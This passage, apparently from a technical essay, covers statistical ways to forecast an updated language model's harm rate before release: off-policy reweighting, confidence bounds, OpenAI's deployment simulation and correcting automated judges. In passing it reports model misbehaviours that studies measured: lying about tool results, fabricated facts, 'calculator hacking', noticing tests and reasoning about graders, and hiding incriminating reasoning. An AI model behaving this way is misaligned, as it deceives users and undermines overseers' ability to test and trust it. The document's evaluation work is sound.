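The noise in the second step is what makes reusing the data legitimate. It limits how much any one record can influence which candidates survive. If $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record, then for any set $E$ of possible selections,

$$\Pr(\text{selection from }D\in E)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(\text{selection from }D'\in E).$$

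When $\varepsilon$ is small, the selection depends only weakly on chance features of the data set, so less correction for luck is needed. The same condition defines differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individuals.

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on data from a randomized experiment with text messages at a large technology company. They compared 2,949 rules for deciding which of two treatments each user gets. A rule had to keep at least as many users as the baseline, which gave everyone the same treatment, and its messaging cost could be up to 50% higher. Bonferroni would have to divide the 10% error probability among 5,898 tests, two per rule. With 12,000 observations and strict guarantees, SNPL found an acceptable new rule in 99.3% of simulations, compared with at most 34% for the alternatives, and it never returned a rule that broke a guardrail.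 With 4,000 observations and a looser type of guarantee, Bonferroni chose rules with larger gains than SNPL did. The "true" values in these simulations were estimates from the full test set.

For a language model developer with ten checkpoints, I expect the Seldonian split to be the better choice. SNPL can assess thousands of rules with data from one experiment because the rules all choose between the same two treatments, and the experiment recorded the results of both. A new checkpoint writes replies that appear in no existing record, so each checkpoint normally needs its own set of labeled replies. Testing all ten with a Bonferroni correction would take about 3.2 million labeled replies, while choosing one on a smaller sample and then fully testing only that one takes 163,000 plus the smaller sample.

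## Can old logs be reweighted to judge a new model?

The developer in the worked example has a record of millions of conversations with the baseline and knows how some of them turned out. Off-policy evaluation uses that record to estimate how well the candidate would perform before anyone uses it. The usual method, importance weighting, weights each logged reply by the candidate's probability of writing it divided by the baseline's. This works well when a policy picks from a few options, but for long replies it can require more data than any developer could collect.

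### How the weights work

Let $\ell_i$ be 1 if logged reply $i$ was harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimated harm rate of the candidate is

$$\hat H_c = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_c(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_b(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because the baseline's probabilities cancel. In any context $x$,

$$\sum_y \pi_b(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_b(y\mid x)}\,\ell(x,y)=\sum_y \pi_c(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

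The cancellation requires that the baseline could have written every harmful reply the candidate might write. A harmful reply that the baseline never gives is missing from the log, so the estimated harm is too low. Language models give every token some probability, but many systems cut off the least likely tokens when they write a reply. An update may also add a tool that the baseline never had.

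In the earlier health question, the baseline gave three answers 600, 300 and 100 times, with 6, 9 and 4 harmful outcomes. The candidate would give these answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so the weights are 0.83, 0.33 and 4. The weighted harmful outcomes are 5, 3 and 16, for a total of 24 in 1,000. This gives the candidate an estimated harm rate of 2.4%, compared with 1.9% for the baseline.

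Two-thirds of that estimate comes from four conversations. The effective sample size measures how far uneven weights reduce the value of a log:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here it is 488, so the 1,000 outcomes are worth roughly as much as 488 outcomes from the candidate itself.

### Clipping and the doubly robust estimator

Clipping replaces every weight above some maximum with that maximum. This makes the estimate more stable but biases estimated harm downward. With a maximum of 2, the effective sample size in the health example rises to 753, while estimated harm falls from 2.4% to 1.6%. The candidate then looks safer than the baseline because clipping halved the weight of the answer that made it worse.

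The doubly robust estimator adds a model $\hat g(x,y)$ that predicts the chance of harm, such as an automated judge. One version scores $N$ new replies from the candidate, then uses the log to correct the judge:

$$\hat H_{\text{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(x_j,\tilde y_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(\ell_i-\hat g(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

Suppose the judge predicts harm rates of 1%, 3% and 2% for the three answers, but the log shows 4% for the third. The judge's predictions alone would give the candidate an estimated harm rate of 1.6%. The correction adds 0.8 points, which brings the estimate back to 2.4%.

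The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the judge's predictions are right. A good judge also leaves only small errors to reweight, so the estimate varies less. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill) extended the estimator and often reduced the mean squared error by orders of magnitude compared with existing methods. But the developer has to build the judge, and if both the judge and the weights are bad, the estimate will be bad too. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves that when nearly all the weights are close to zero, the correction from reweighting becomes negligible and the judge's errors remain.

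### Confidence bounds from a log

A release decision needs a bound as well as an estimate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out how to compute one when a few weights may be enormous. They assume that every outcome is a value between 0 and 1, with higher values better. Each weighted outcome $X_i$ is then at least zero, and cutting it off at a maximum $c$ can only lower the average. A lower bound on the average of $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$ is therefore also a lower bound on the new policy's value. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

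$$V(\pi_c)\;\ge\;\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2\,s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar Y$ and $s_Y^2$ are the mean and variance of the cut-off values. A small $c$ discards value, while a large one widens the last term. The method picks $c$ on a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest.

They tested it on 100,000 recorded runs of mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Each run had up to 20 steps, and the average weighted outcome was 0.191. Weighted outcomes could be as large as about 2.5 billion, but the largest observed was 316. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, which is useless for a value that cannot be negative. An inequality that uses the observed variance gave −129,703, and one that depends on the largest observed outcome gave 0.055. The new bound was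 0.154.

Cutting off the weights of harmful replies would understate harm, so a developer using this method to measure harm has to count safe conversations as value and turn a lower bound on safety into an upper bound on harm. The weights of all the safe conversations then add noise. If they were as uneven as in the health example, a margin of 10 in 100,000 would take about 775 million conversations, or a year and a half of the assistant's traffic. A developer who knew that no weight could exceed 4 could bound harm directly with about 1.2 million conversations. Testing the candidate's own replies takes about 163,000.

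*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses such bounds to choose a new policy. It applies the Seldonian split, using a fifth of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. Since the proven bound tends to be too cautious, the paper also offers Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much the average varies.

They compared the proven bound, the t-test and the bootstrap in 100,000 simulated trials with an allowed error rate of 5%, on data with a long upper tail like that of weighted outcomes. The proven bound never failed. The t-test was too cautious in small samples, but its error rate approached 5% in larger ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. These results are for lower bounds. For an upper bound on harm, a long upper tail makes the t-test too lenient, as it was with rare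 harms in the previous section.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that bounds based on importance weighting can require prohibitive amounts of data, so a developer may not have enough logs to use even a good one.

### Letting a new policy take over

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, turned these bounds into a deployment rule. Their algorithm learns a new policy from the deployed policy's log and computes confidence bounds on the value of both. The new policy takes over only when

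$$\text{lower bound}(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;\text{upper bound}(\pi_{\text{deployed}}).$$

This is stricter than requiring the two estimates to match. A candidate exactly as good as the deployed policy would almost never replace it, so a developer who wants an update for its other merits would have to add a margin.

Jagerman and colleagues tested the rule with simulated feedback on three text-classification and three document-ranking data sets. With $\delta=0.05$, their theorem allows a 10% chance of deploying a worse policy at any given check. They saw no such deployment in their tests. But the theorem doesn't limit the chance of making at least one mistake over millions of checks.

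The rule helped most when feedback was poor. On one ranking data set with nearly random clicks, a method that learned directly from live users fell significantly below the baseline during the first 100,000 rounds, while the safe algorithm kept using the baseline. The safe algorithm also kept using the baseline on the other two sets, but there its caution meant missing better rankings. On one of them, the live learner raised ranking quality to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the safe algorithm stayed at 0.32.

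A version that compared the estimates without confidence bounds was just as safe in these experiments and often improved faster. I don't expect that to hold for harms as rare as 20 in 100,000, because a few conversations can reverse the comparison.

Old logs also contain no data on options the old policy couldn't choose. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) used the 2015 bound as a constraint in a simulated movie recommender, where the old policy could show 800 of 1,000 movies. The constrained learner almost always met the safety requirement, but it barely recommended the 200 new movies because they never appeared in the log and so added nothing to the new policy's proven value. Kiyohara and colleagues propose relaxing the constraint over several deployments, as a safety margin builds up.

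### Why long replies defeat the method

Small differences between the two models multiply over the tokens of a reply, as they did for the ratio cap. Suppose the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. The weights must average 1, which makes the mean logarithm $-\sigma^2/2$ and the KL divergence $\kappa=\sigma^2/2$. The effective share of a large log is then

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb E[w^2]}=e^{-\sigma^2}=e^{-2\kappa}.$$

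The last column shows how many logged conversations the developer would need for an effective sample of 10,000, the size of the smallest clean test that could pass a candidate.

| KL divergence per reply (nats) | Effective share of the log | Logged conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96% | 10,400 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 27,000 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 546,000 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 220 million |
| 20 | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 2 × 10²¹ |

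At 10 million conversations a week, collecting enough logs for the last row would take more than four trillion years, even though 20 nats over a 750-token reply is only 0.027 nats per token. Longer conversations are worse because the weights of successive replies also multiply. Five replies at 2 nats each add up to 10 nats, which leaves an effective share of two in a billion.

The failure can also make a dangerous model look safe. At 20 nats, half of the total weight belongs to about one reply in eight billion. An ordinary log would contain no such reply, so nearly every weight and the estimated harm would be close to zero. The average weight should be about 1, so an average far below that is a warning.

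A strict ratio cap of $B$ would prevent this, because $\mathbb E[w^2]$ could not exceed $B$ and the effective share would be at least $1/B$. A cap of 1.5 would keep the effective share at two-thirds or more, but few useful updates would satisfy it.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried reweighting in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They used logged responses from Llama 3.3 70B to estimate the quality of four alternatives, and treated GPT-5's scores as the standard of truth. They also smoothed the weights because the raw ones were very uneven.

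| Model to be judged | Effective share, raw weights | Effective share, smoothed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new random seed | 26.2% | 99.0% |
| Same model, changed instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Deliberately unhelpful model | 0.4% | 84.6% |

Smoothing the weights fixed the effective sample size but did not make the estimates reliable. When the researchers used the estimates to pick the better of two models, they were right 38% of the time with raw weights and 47% with smoothed weights, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 94% of the time when they instead scored new replies from each model with a calibrated judge. A doubly robust estimate, which also used the log, was no more accurate.

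Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage, because only 19 to 49% of the logged replies were typical of the three models that differed from the baseline. Smoothing evens out the weights, but it can't supply replies that the baseline never wrote. The model in the first row is identical to the baseline and should have an effective share of about 100%, so the probabilities reported by the hosting service must also have been unreliable. A developer with direct access to both models might avoid much of that error, but the study can't separate it from the effect of poor coverage.

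### Methods that avoid the weights

In recent work, Xiang and colleagues reweight old replies without using exact probabilities. They convert each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then generate new replies with the candidate and give more weight to the old labeled replies that lie near them. They use these weights to correct an automated judge, much as in the doubly robust estimator.

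In one test, researchers estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's replies to those of other models. The new method's average error was 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 9 to 13 for a doubly robust estimator and 41 for plain importance weighting. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the researchers couldn't access the models' probabilities and had to estimate the weights with a classifier.

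An error of 3 percentage points is 3,000 in 100,000, a hundred times the tolerance in the worked example. The proof also assumes that the judge makes similar errors on replies with similar embeddings. This assumption is risky for rare harms, for the same reason that SPIBB's partial counts don't carry over to text.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates models that act over many steps by learning a simulator from logged runs and letting the new model act inside it. This avoids probability ratios, but the harm estimate depends on whether the simulator reproduces the rare events that lead to harm.

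Reweighting whole replies after a substantial update is still impractical despite this work. When someone can judge harm by reading a reply, it is better to have the candidate answer the old prompts again.

### When only the log contains the outcome

Some harm appears only in what users do after a reply. If we generate the candidate's reply to the man who stopped taking his medicine, we can see whether it congratulates him, but not whether he ends up in hospital. The log may contain such outcomes for the baseline's replies.

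The developer can make the weights manageable by sorting replies into a few kinds. Suppose the log has 10,000 conversations like this one, with later outcomes. The baseline urged 9,000 users to call a doctor, and 90 of them came to harm. It congratulated the other 1,000, and 80 of them came to harm. The candidate would congratulate 20% of users instead of 10%, so conversations where the baseline urged a call get a weight of 0.89 and the others get a weight of 2. The candidate's estimated harm rate is then 2.4%, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. The effective sample size is about 90% of the log, however long the replies are.

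This assumes that replies of the same kind have the same effect no matter which model writes them. If a candidate's congratulations were more persuasive, it could do more harm than estimated.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reweights logs from a health coach built on a language model. The weights apply to the coach's choice of tool and style, not to its wording. At most 0.29% of them reached the clipping limit of 50. But the pilot had only 23 sessions, and the paper evaluates each turn separately without claiming an unbiased estimate of long-run effects. Estimating those effects would mean multiplying the weights across turns. In a small log, that soon puts most of the weight on a few sessions, even with only a few choices per turn.

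## Can replayed conversations predict harm after release?

A developer can give the old prompts to the candidate and count the harmful answers, instead of reweighting the baseline's old replies. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues checked whether its forecasts came true. The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right, but on average they were no better than assuming that nothing would change, and one was too low by a factor of 21.

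### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the baseline. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
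4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that an automated grader will follow for each kind, and count. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the candidate's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is to check whether the list missed an important kind of misbehavior, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast rates were to the observed ones.

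The candidate writes only the final reply. If the man who stopped his medicine is on his fifth message, the baseline wrote the first four replies and may already have urged him to call a doctor. The simulation therefore can't show how the candidate and a user influence each other over a long exchange. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates didn't meaningfully improve.

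### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before answering. It excludes enterprise customers, traffic from developers' own applications, and conversations with file attachments, so the results describe only part of real use.

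GPT-5 graded the replies in 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine cover kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made the forecasts when the outcomes already existed. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. They made these later forecasts, which are the main ones, after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

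The researchers compared the simulation with two other ways of predicting the rates. One used OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs, each of which had made one of these alternatives look worse than it was. They corrected both, which made the simulation compare less favorably.

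### Which way a rate will move

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. These cases cover only disallowed content, because OpenAI has no challenging prompts for the other categories. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

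The comparison covers only 13 cases. The simulation alone was right in five, and the challenging prompts alone were right in none. If the two methods were equally good, a split this favorable to the simulation would occur about 3% of the time. But three of those five cases concern extremism, where the challenging prompts drew no bad replies from any model, and the study counts such a tie as a wrong forecast. The forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues presents the 92% as a result for GPT-5.4, but only four of the 13 cases came from that release.

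A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. For a release decision, the most serious mistake is to miss an increase. Fourteen of the 27 rates rose, and the simulation forecast a fall in five of those. In the worst of the five, it forecast that GPT-5.2 would produce about a third less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

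### How close the forecast rates were

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

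The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are always common and others always rare. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
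|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The registered test scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising it made the outcome. For $K$ bad replies among $N$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big],$$

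and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It beat the challenging prompts in six of nine categories and on average (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count that as confirmation, because they had corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The March 6 forecasts, the only ones made before release, beat neither rival by a statistically significant margin.

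The simulation beat the assumption of no change more often in categories where the rate changed a lot. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate moved by more than a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it moved less. When the rate of lying about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly, while a developer relying on the old rate would have had no warning of the increase.

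### Why the calculator-hacking forecast failed

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as though it were searching. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Because the forecast was well below the worked example's tolerance of 30 per 100,000, a developer using that limit would have approved the model, and the released model would have exceeded it.

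To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations are then the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any difference in the rate comes from the simulated environment. Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate when model $X$ answers conversations taken from model $Y$, and $r(X)$ the real rate for $X$. The error of the forecast splits into two factors:

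$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{different conversations}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{unfaithful environment}}.$$

If the environment had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was that they generated replies with a different system from the one that serves users, and they say they have since fixed it.

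OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 supports this. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations in the newer pipeline, the median error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2, and most errors were small enough to be chance. But this tests only the replay environment. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the pipeline had changed too much. It therefore used the new pipeline for GPT-5.6 without having published a check of its forecasts against real outcomes.

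Changes in what users ask caused smaller errors, but they complicate the comparison after release. Misbehavior rates typically varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and now think recent ones would work better. If a rate rises after release, the new model may not be the cause. A developer can check by running both models on the same days.

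### Failures that nobody was tracking

The automated search in step 3 would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release, according to a test Williams and colleagues ran afterwards. (OpenAI writes at one point in its announcement that the method did find it before release, but elsewhere writes "would have".) This result is encouraging, but it is only one example, and calculator hacking was a fairly common failure.

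When the researchers searched 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of misbehavior. To work out how rare a failure this could rule out, they assumed that the search catches anything that occurs at least ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds. They then looked for the lowest rate $\theta$ at which

$$\Pr\big[\text{fewer than 10 cases in 700,000}\big]\le\frac{0.05}{10}.$$

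The answer is about 2.9 in 100,000, the rate that would produce 20 cases on average. The weak point is the assumption that the search is perfect, because the researchers tested the search on only one new failure, calculator hacking.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the combined probability of all kinds of failure not yet seen. The bound builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of conversations. If four kinds of failure each appear once in 100,000 replayed conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 4 in 100,000.

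A developer would want to check this figure repeatedly and stop testing once it is low enough, but doing so invalidates an ordinary confidence bound. Li and colleagues treat testing as a series of bets that the next conversation will contain no new failures. A long enough run of conversations without new failures rules out a high probability of them, and the resulting bound holds whenever the developer stops. On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than bounds based directly on Good–Turing. The method still requires someone to recognize a failure when it appears.

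### Whether the model notices the simulation

A forecast could also fail because the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Williams and colleagues looked for this in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify conversations as real or as tests. They also monitored GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how graders or overseers will respond. The June version of the paper by Williams and colleagues gives these rates:

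| Sign of awareness | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

Most traditional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

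Two of these rates are clearly lower in simulation than in real use. One reply in the paper's forum discussion suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test, and that this explains the gap when the simulation doesn't imitate tools. The mismatch is still far smaller than in the traditional tests.

Both reasoning measures depend on the model writing down what it suspects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so the results for GPT-5.2 may not apply to newer models.

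### Agents that use tools

A developer can replay a chat using only its text. Coding agents also read files, run commands and send requests, so replaying their work means restoring the files and services they used to their earlier state, which may not be possible. Running an unreleased model on live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, and gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

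- the record of what happened in the original task
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

GPT-5.4 then judged which of two continuations of the same task was real and which was simulated. Without the extra help, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the judge was not easy to fool. But GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools' responses, and a different judge might detect differences that it missed.

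Misbehavior rates were similar when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, with differences roughly within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's actual behavior.

The record of the original task helps less when the candidate takes a very different path, and an update that acts in new ways is also the most likely to cause new harm. OpenAI uses the method for agents despite this limitation. In its simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

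### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI has its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public set of a million conversations. Its creators collected them in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

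Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which the graders had used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work. This is not surprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

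They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. For the 11 models that also appear in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment audit, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge may be "marking its own homework". Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

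OpenAI invented the method, tested it on its own models and graded the replies with its own model. The same graders scored the forecasts and the outcomes, so if they miss a kind of harm, it is absent from both and the forecast still looks accurate. The registered forecasts and published failures make the results more credible, but no independent replication appears to exist. Li and colleagues call OpenAI's study the closest to their own work, but they build on it without retesting it.

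### What a release rule can take from a forecast

The errors for GPT-5.4 were lopsided. In none of the 20 categories was the forecast more than 1.5 times the real rate, but in nine the real rate was more than 1.5 times the forecast. A developer could allow for this by multiplying each forecast by a safety factor before comparing it with the tolerance. With the worked example's tolerance of 30 in 100,000, the published rates give:

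| Safety factor | GPT-5.4 categories where it would have been enough | Highest forecast that passes, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 8 of 20 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 11 of 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 of 20 | 15 |
| 3.6 | 19 of 20 | 8.3 |
| 21 | 20 of 20 | 1.4 |

A candidate as safe as the baseline, at 20 in 100,000, could pass only with a safety factor of 1.5 or less, which would have been too small for nearly half the categories. Replaying more conversations wouldn't help much, because the 163,000 calculated earlier reduce the error from chance but not the error from a replay environment that differs from real use. If the newer pipeline's forecasts prove accurate to within a factor of 1.2, the rule becomes practical, because a forecast of up to 25 in 100,000 could pass.

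For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that flaws common to both would cancel out. A developer can turn this comparison into a forecast by scaling the old model's real rate:

$$\text{forecast}=r(\text{old})\times\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{old}\to\text{old})}.$$

For harassment in GPT-5.4, the scaled forecast is 54, much closer to the real 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But across the study's 27 disallowed-content forecasts, scaling reduces the median error only from about 1.55 to 1.4. The scaled forecast for extremism in GPT-5.1 is ten times too low because the old rate was close to zero.

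OpenAI then looked for categories where the two simulations differed by a statistically significant amount at the 10% level. This test has the same weakness as the regression checks discussed earlier.

Unlike most safety scores, a forecast of this kind can be proved wrong, and the developer can use the error from each release to set the next safety factor. But testing the forecast exposes real users to any extra harm. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's outcomes between 7 and 21 days after release. Suppose the developer in the worked example forecasts 20 harmful conversations in 100,000, releases the candidate to everyone, and the real rate is 35. Over three weeks, there would be 4,500 extra harmful conversations, 45 times the rollout budget. If one user in a hundred had the candidate, there would be 45 extra, which is within the budget. The developer could still detect the error, because it would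 count about 105 harmful conversations instead of the 60 implied by the forecast, a difference far too large to be chance.

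## What makes an offline harm estimate wrong?

The calculator-hacking forecast was 21 times too low mainly because the replay environment differed from the real product. Even with a replay environment that matches the product exactly, an estimate can be wrong because the judge may miscount, the test may be too small to contain the failure, or people may use the released model in ways that don't appear in the old conversations.

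### When the judge miscounts

Suppose an automated judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If the model produces 20 harmful replies in 100,000, the judge flags 18 of them along with about 100 harmless ones. The reported rate is 118 in 100,000, almost six times the true rate. If a candidate's true rate were three times as high, at 60 in 100,000, the reported rate would be 154, only about 30% higher.

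A developer who knows the judge's error rates can undo this. Let $s$ be the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, $f$ the share of harmless replies that it flags, $H$ the true harm rate and $R$ the reported one. Then

$$R = sH + f(1-H), \qquad\text{so}\qquad H=\frac{R-f}{s-f}.$$

With the numbers above, $(0.00118-0.001)/(0.9-0.001)$ recovers the true rate of 20 in 100,000. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The paper shows that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below $f/(f+1-s)$ and too low when it is above. For this judge the dividing line is about 1%, so its raw rate is too high for ordinary traffic and too low for a set of hostile prompts, where a true rate of 20% would be measured as 18%.

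The error rates themselves have to come from somewhere. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual procedure: people label a calibration set, and the developer counts how often the judge agrees with them on each kind of reply. With $n$ replies in the test, $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful replies in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

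$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{R(1-R)}{n}+(1-H)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+H^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

For rare harms, the middle term dominates. Even with a million test replies and 10,000 hand-labeled harmless ones, the margin at 95% confidence is about 58 in 100,000, nearly twice the worked example's tolerance. Reducing the part of the margin that comes from $f$ to 10 in 100,000 would take about 330,000 hand-labeled harmless replies, twice the 163,000 conversations the developer would need if people labeled everything instead of using a judge.

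Having people read only the conversations that the judge flags takes much less work. In a test of 163,000 conversations from a model with a harm rate of 20 in 100,000, the judge would flag about 192, and a person could read those and remove the false alarms in a little over three hours. The developer then divides the confirmed count by $s$ to account for the harmful replies that the judge missed.

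That leaves $s$ to estimate, usually from replies already known to be harmful. If the judge catches 90 of 100 such replies, its true detection rate could still be as low as 84% at 95% confidence. More seriously, the known cases come from older models, and a new model's harmful replies may be harder to recognize.

### Combining human and automated labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of automated ones. It takes human labels on the candidate's own replies, so it doesn't depend on an older calibration. In the version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests, the estimate is

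$$\hat H=\bar Y_{\text{labeled}}+\lambda\left(R_{\text{all}}-R_{\text{labeled}}\right).$$

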